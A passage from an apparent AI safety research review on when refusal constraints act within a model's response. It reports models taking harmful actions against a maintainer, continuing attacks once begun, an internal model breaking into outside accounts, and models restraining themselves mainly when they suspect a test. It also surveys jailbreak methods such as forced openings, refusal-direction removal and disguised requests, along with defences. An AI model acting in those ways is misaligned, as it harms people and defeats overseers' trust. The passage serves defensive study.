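A low rate in the second column doesn't always mean a constraint worked. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so g, in the earlier notation, may have been negative. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for text before using all its turns, so its 8% may be too low.

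Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never carried out an attack from the start of a challenge, but all three frequently continued one in the replay. We would expect this if a constraint were stronger before an attack begins than afterwards. XenoSpectrum similarly summarises the October findings as showing that early recognition of harm reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The comparison between the challenges and the replay is rough because the replay also counted preparation as an attack and used a single scenario.

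The setup also matters a great deal. In Anthropic's own replication of a misconfigured challenge, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation.

Newer Claude models clearly attacked less, but AISI and Anthropic explain this differently. Anthropic suspects changes to its training are responsible. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI's researchers point out that the newer models also recognise alignment tests more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs through the challenges, much less often than the newer models. A model that holds back because it suspects a test might attack when it does not suspect one.

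Internal measurements from Anthropic's general audits confirm that test awareness can affect what the models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of audit transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ little on this measure, although only Opus 5 attacked in the replay. That slightly favours a difference in training as the explanation, but the audits covered other situations, and AISI's researchers saw more signs of test awareness in Opus 5.5's reasoning during the replay.

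### Stopping after the choice

A constraint that does not prevent a harmful initial choice could still stop the action before it takes effect, or lead the model to undo it afterwards. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested how closely a harmful choice is linked to the resulting tool call. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful.

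In the simplest version, the model chose between harm and refusal with a single letter. The researchers measured the difference between the two letters' scores,

d = z_harm − z_refuse

which is a direct measurement of g − c for that choice. They separately estimated how important the model considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm. A weighted sum of the two explained more than half of the variation in d on conflicts kept out of the fit. A more important goal shifted the model towards harm, and a more severe harm shifted it towards refusal. In this setting, harm information looks causally used, and outweighed when the goal matters enough. However, the prompt spelled out both options, so the model didn't have to notice the harm on its own.

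When the model went on to act, its single-token choice almost perfectly predicted the tool call it generated, so it must have rarely changed its choice before the call. A check limited to the tokens in between would have prevented few harmful calls, although this result comes from one fairly old model and from conflicts built for the experiment.

In more realistic versions, the model had to work through a simulated mailbox. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

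P(harmful action) = P(reaching a decision) × P(harm | decision)

A 5% rate of harmful actions could mean that the model reaches a decision in every run and chooses harm in 5% of them, or that it reaches a decision in only 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those. The rates in the mailbox tests were low mostly because of runs in which the model never reached a decision, so they are weak evidence of how well refusal would hold once the model had found the relevant facts.

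Reversals after an action has taken effect are even less reassuring. In the AISI replays, models that stopped attacking typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. In one of Anthropic's September incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that its environment was real and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model continued the attack in most runs.

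## Attempts to make the constraint act throughout the response

If a model's refusals depend mostly on the start of its reply, developers can protect the rest by recreating the start of the turn later in the reply, training the model to break off partway through, or letting it take back text it has already written. Each defence changes when the constraint can act, so tests of these defences also provide evidence about when the constraint is active.

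### Inserting a fresh assistant header

Zhang and colleagues took the first approach in Any-Depth Alignment. At regular intervals, the software copies the conversation so far, adds a new assistant header to the copy, and uses it to check the answer. If the check finds nothing, the original answer continues.

The method has two versions. In the rethinking version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If they contain a refusal, the software returns that refusal and ends the answer. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the model's internal state at one of the header tokens, without the model writing anything new, and the software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful.

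Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 600,000 examples per model, using states taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless conversations. Probes at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. Probes at the last generated word did consistently worse.

The header may give a clearer signal than the last generated word partly because its text is always the same, so any difference between two states there must come from the text before it. The last generated word varies, and the state there mainly serves to predict the next word. This can't be the whole explanation, because a line break is also always the same, and inserting one gave a much weaker signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token that names the assistant's role gave one of the clearest readings, even without the rest of the header.

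The accuracy figures may overstate how well the probe detects harmful text. The same jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful training texts and the forced openings for the main test, so the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style. In a test with four kinds of attack prompt, the model under attack wrote the harmful text itself. The probe still lowered the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%, which suggests that it detects more than the GPT model's style.

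### A running assessment or a new one?

Zhang and colleagues describe the inserted header as unlocking a judgement that the model already holds, which would mean that the model checks for safety at every step but something else outweighs the result. The header could instead prompt a new judgement, in which case the model checks only at the start of its response and the software makes it check again by inserting the header.

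The best evidence on this question comes from one harmful conversation in which researchers tracked seven refusal-related features inside Gemma-2. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text and became strongly active at the inserted header. This favours the view that the model makes a new judgement at the header, at least for refusal. But the evidence covers only one conversation, and the researchers took the features from tools built for the base model, not the chat model.

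The header's position can attend to everything before it, including information about harm that earlier positions computed while predicting the next word. The model could therefore have recognized the harm before the header, even if the push to refuse first arises there. This would match what Weng and colleagues found in reasoning models, where harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning but the push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer.

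In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, too, the header made harm detectable without always making the model refuse. The header probe detected nearly all the harmful text, but the model refused less reliably when it had to write after the header.

Researchers could test this further by removing the harm information from the generated words before inserting the header. If the header's reading disappeared, it must have depended on an assessment already computed at the earlier positions; otherwise, the model would be working out the harmfulness afresh.

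### Six defences after 500 harmful tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with others on Gemma-2-9B, after forcing the model to begin its response with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The false alarms in the table come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from XSTest's questions that sound dangerous but are safe.

| Defence | AdvBench: refused or blocked | Lowest rate on four harmful benchmarks | False alarms, MMLU | False alarms, XSTest |
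|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse mid-response | 58.1% | 47.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its text is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Separate guard model (Llama Guard 4) | 94.6% | 91.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian 3.3) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, model writes | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
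| Inserted header, probe reads | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The first two rows are counts of refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. The guard models and the probe only have to classify the text, which is easier because the model doesn't have to abandon a sentence midway. Asking the model about its own text worked almost as well as the probe. After 500 harmful tokens the harm is obvious, so the probe's main advantages are its few false alarms and its speed.

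The XSTest figures for the separate checks include only those checks' own alarms. Someone using Gemma with the header probe would still get the model's own refusals, which affect 14% of these questions.

Further training also weakened the probe less than it weakened refusal. In a version of Gemma trained to refuse mid-response, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut refusals after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. After 1,000 steps, the header probe still caught more than 99%. Cao and colleagues similarly found that harm remained detectable at the end of the request in models whose refusals had weakened.

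Training on harmful examples did more damage, but the probe still caught about 90% in Gemma. None of these tests used an attack designed to fool the probe, so they provide little evidence about how it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

### Training a model to break off

Qi and colleagues developed the training behind the 58.1% figure. Their recovery examples consist of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The training minimises

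α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful beginning. The second keeps the model's answers y′ to harmless instructions x′ close to what they were before. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to zero in half of the harmful examples, which is ordinary refusal training, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest.

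In these training examples, the refusal starts wherever the harmful text stops, even mid-sentence. Ordinary training data rarely contains such examples. They also train the model to resist the pressure to finish a sentence, which seems to have delayed Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal.

With 256 of these examples, the share of harmful outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a 5-token opening and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token opening. The model's predictions at later positions also moved further from the base model's. Its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

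The gains were smaller for attacks that the examples didn't imitate. The success rate of an optimised nonsense suffix on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The trained model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

Later tests show the limits of the protection. Zhang's comparison used a 500-token opening, five times as long as the longest one in training. If the chance of refusing is the same at every token, a 58.1% refusal rate within 50 tokens means about 1.7% per token. That is close to the 2% rate for the every-step check in the toy model and far above the undefended model's rate of under 0.01%. But the overall refusal rate would be the same if the model always broke off for 58% of the requests and never for the rest, and then a longer answer would bring no further protection.

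Disguised requests are a bigger problem. AutoDAN, which rewrites a request in fluent language, succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% on the original. Unlike a forced opening, a disguise can make it harder for the model to detect that the request is harmful.

Examples in the prompt can also teach a model to break off a harmful answer it has begun. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models a few sample answers that start by agreeing and then turn to a refusal with a word such as "however". With these examples, the success rate of an attack that forces the first six tokens of the answer fell from 73.1% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 92.1% to 16.0% in Vicuna-7B, but only from 92.5% to 83.7% in Mistral-7B. They measured success by checking the answers for refusal phrases. Sample answers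 that refused from the first word usually helped much less.

The models probably use the sample answers mainly as a pattern to copy. When Xue and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with a related model that had no safety training, the safety training gave no extra protection, with or without the sample answers. Copying the pattern also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests. The defence became much weaker when an attacker combined the forced opening with instructions that discouraged refusal.

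### Protecting tokens and protecting layers

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call DeepRefusal to train models to withstand two kinds of attack. The first is a forced opening, which attacks refusal across the tokens of a reply, and the second is removal of the refusal direction, which attacks it within each forward pass.

They first computed a single refusal direction r̂, of length one, in the same way as Arditi and colleagues. During training, they removed it from the internal state h at random layers and tokens:

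h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂·h) r̂

Q is 1 for a random half of the layers, M is 1 for a random half of the tokens, and both are otherwise 0. The direction is therefore missing from about a quarter of the layer and token combinations at any one time, and the model still has to refuse. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi's method.

The next table shows how often three attacks succeeded against versions of Llama-3-8B, including versions given only one of the two parts of the training.

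| Version of Llama-3-8B | Forced opening | Refusal direction removed | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training added | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| Random removal during training | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.6% | 1.2% | 45.7% |

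Recovery examples protected the model against forced openings but hardly against removal of the direction. Random removal protected it against removal of the direction but hardly against forced openings. A refusal can therefore have several internal routes to the output but happen only at the start of the reply, or be available at many tokens but depend on a single direction. "Deeper" safety training can mean either kind of protection, and having one does not ensure the other.

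Random removal also seems to help with disguised requests (last column), perhaps because a disguise weakens the refusal signal similarly. But the benefit isn't reliable. After the full DeepRefusal training, requests hidden in code still succeeded 73.5% of the time in Mistral-7B, and removing the refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time in Llama-2-7B.

The protection against removal appeared quite suddenly as Xie and colleagues raised the probability of removing the direction during training. Removing the direction from the trained model still produced harmful answers 73.5% of the time at a probability of 0.3, but only 3.3% of the time at 0.5 (0.2% in the main comparison). The trained model then refused 28.5% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with 20.0% when the training included no removal and 49.5% when it removed the direction everywhere.

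The circuit breaker method in the last row (Zou et al., 2024) trains a model to suppress the internal states that go with harmful output. The model doesn't have to choose a refusal word, so the suppression can take effect at any token where those states arise. Young's proof that training signals vanish late in a response doesn't cover this kind of training.

In Xie's tests, circuit breakers kept the success rate of forced openings at 5.4% or below in all four models. They were less effective against requests hidden in code, perhaps because these requests don't produce the states that the training suppressed. When the method stops an answer, the output tends to become gibberish, which prevents the harm but gives the user no explanation.

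Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school maths from 75.4% to 42.8%. This may be a copying error, because the table gives the same maths and general-knowledge scores for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, and those scores would be close to Mistral-7B's without them.

### Taking text back

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to apply the constraint after harmful text has begun. The model learns to produce a special reset token when it detects that its partial answer is unsafe, then write a safe answer from scratch. The unsafe draft stays in the model's input while it writes the replacement, which can help it avoid repeating the problem. The software deletes everything up to the reset token before returning the result. The model can reset only once per answer, but its second attempts were almost always safe.

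This check comes too late to influence the words already written. It can still come before the commitment point if the software holds the answer back until it is complete. If the user sees the words as the model writes them, deleting them afterwards achieves much less. The reset also depends on the model recognising the harm, so an attack that stops the model from recognising it would probably prevent the reset too.

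Later work tried to make backtracking more efficient. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that discarding pages of text because of one toxic sentence is wasteful, so its method goes back to any earlier point in the answer and replaces only what is needed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and states how far to go back, so it doesn't have to copy out the faulty passage. In the same paper, a stronger model judged that a model trained on data made with the 2025 recipe gave clearly worse ordinary answers than a standard model.

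### Models that do not write from left to right

An ordinary language model chooses the words of its answer in order, so it is hard to tell whether safety depends on being early in the process or early in the text. Diffusion language models separate the two. They start with every position in the response masked. In each round, they predict a word for every masked position, keep some of the predictions and mask the rest again. In the standard versions, a kept word never changes.

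Before the first round, *Beyond Token Positions* used this to place a short phrase of agreement at different points in a 128-token response. The model then filled in the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Where the phrase stood | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
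| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase appeared equally early in the process each time, so the differences between the rows come from its position in the text. Agreement near the end of the response still led to many harmful answers in LLaDA but had little effect in Dream. Being early in the process therefore clearly matters in LLaDA, but the start of the text matters a great deal in both models.

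*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that the order of writing matters. The paper repeats Qi's comparison of word probabilities between two LLaDA chat models and their base model, using harmful answers filled in from left to right, in order of confidence, and at random. In all three orders, safety training had changed the predictions most in the earliest steps and much less later. With random order, those early steps are scattered across the text. As with Qi's curves, a small difference in the later steps doesn't rule out a weak check there.

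*Beyond Token Positions* also shows that refusal signals rarely survive in unsafe answers. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the leading candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1%. In safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7.4 rounds in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, because the count for a position stops once the model fixes any word there, including a word of agreement.

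The same study tried a remedy that needs no training. If refusal words outweigh words of agreement at an early position for three rounds in a row, the software locks in the refusal word. This lowered harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. Many unsafe answers probably never had a strong and lasting refusal signal, since the remedy should have prevented more of them if most had lost one.

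In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) studied the priming vulnerability, their term for what happens when harmful words are already in place partway through generation. At a chosen round, they replaced the model's predictions with a harmful answer, let the usual masking hide most of it, and had the model continue. When the model generates 128 tokens in 128 rounds, intervening in the first round leaves only one token of the harmful answer in place.

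They then trained LLaDA to recover from such states by rewarding safe and useful answers. For comparison, they trained another copy the same way but always started from a fully masked response.

| Round of the intervention | Original LLaDA: harmful answers | Trained from a blank response | Trained from contaminated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
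| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

Both copies had the same kind of reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the starting point. Practice at starting safely did little to teach the model to recover. Recovery examples gave the same result in left-to-right models. By round 32, about a quarter of the response is harmful words that the model can't change, which leaves little room for a safe answer.

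The recovery training also helped against attacks that change only the request. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the model gets another chance to detect the harm as harmful words appear in its response. The success rate fell from 44.3% to 10.0% for one such attack, but only from 92.7% to 72.3% for another that disguises the request more thoroughly.

In A2D, Jeung and colleagues trained a model to respond more locally. They masked random words in harmful answers and taught the model to fill every gap with the end-of-text marker. For safe answers, the model learned to restore the original words. The constraint therefore applies at every gap, whatever order the model fills them in.

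An attack that gives the model a harmful template with gaps to fill succeeded against the original LLaDA 77% to 84% of the time, depending on which of five writing orders the model used. After the training, it succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. The trained models also almost never supplied the single missing sentence in an otherwise complete harmful answer. An attack that rewords the request still succeeded against them in 8.8% to 22.5% of cases.

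Diffusion models consider every open position in every round. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) found that the repeated rounds gradually suppress unsafe text, which gives these models some resistance to jailbreaks designed for left-to-right models. But embedding the harmful request in a harmless, structured context overcame that resistance, including in Google's Gemini Diffusion.

### False refusals and delay

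The number of harmless requests a defence blocks depends on the model as well as the method. Training to refuse mid-response increased false refusals in Llama-2-7B but not in Gemma-2-9B. A2D caused no refusals on XSTest, but on 70 long harmless prompts that look harmful, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1% and the newer LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. With so few prompts, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

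Methods that change the model's weights add no delay. The header probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the answer is. A separate guard model has to read the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens. With a check every 25 tokens, a 1,000-token answer requires 40 header checks, which take about one second in total if they run one after another. The rethinking version takes longer because each check can add 20 tokens, which means up to 20% more text with a check every 100 tokens and up to 80% more with a check every 25.

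Some defences can save time on plainly harmful requests. A2D, for example, can stop in the first round if the end marker is likely enough at the first open position. With a probability threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected AdvBench requests six times faster and wrongly rejected 1.6% of XSTest's safe questions.

### Short tool calls

Periodic checks can come too late to stop a harmful tool call. A 20-token call can begin and end between two checks 25 tokens apart, and the software may execute it before the second check. Backtracking can also come too late, since a reset token can delete the text of a call but can't reverse an email or payment that the software has already sent.

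For tool calls, the timing of the check should depend on the action instead of the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues propose inserting the header just before the software executes an action, but leave this to future work. The check would then cover the complete call, including the arguments, and still come before the commitment point. A delay of 25 milliseconds would hardly matter for most actions.

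A probe trained on chat answers might not work as well on tool calls, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that harm directions carried over only partly between chat and tool prompts. It is also uncertain how well recovery training would carry over. Qi's openings of up to 100 tokens are longer than many tool calls, but they contain prose. Nawal and colleagues found that refusal training on text reduced harmful calls cleanly in only three of seven models.

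A check before the action also can't make up for missing information. When the booking agents in Zhou's study reached the confirmation page, the email with the medical limit was often no longer in their input. If a header had been inserted at that point, those agents would still have had only the booking details to work from.
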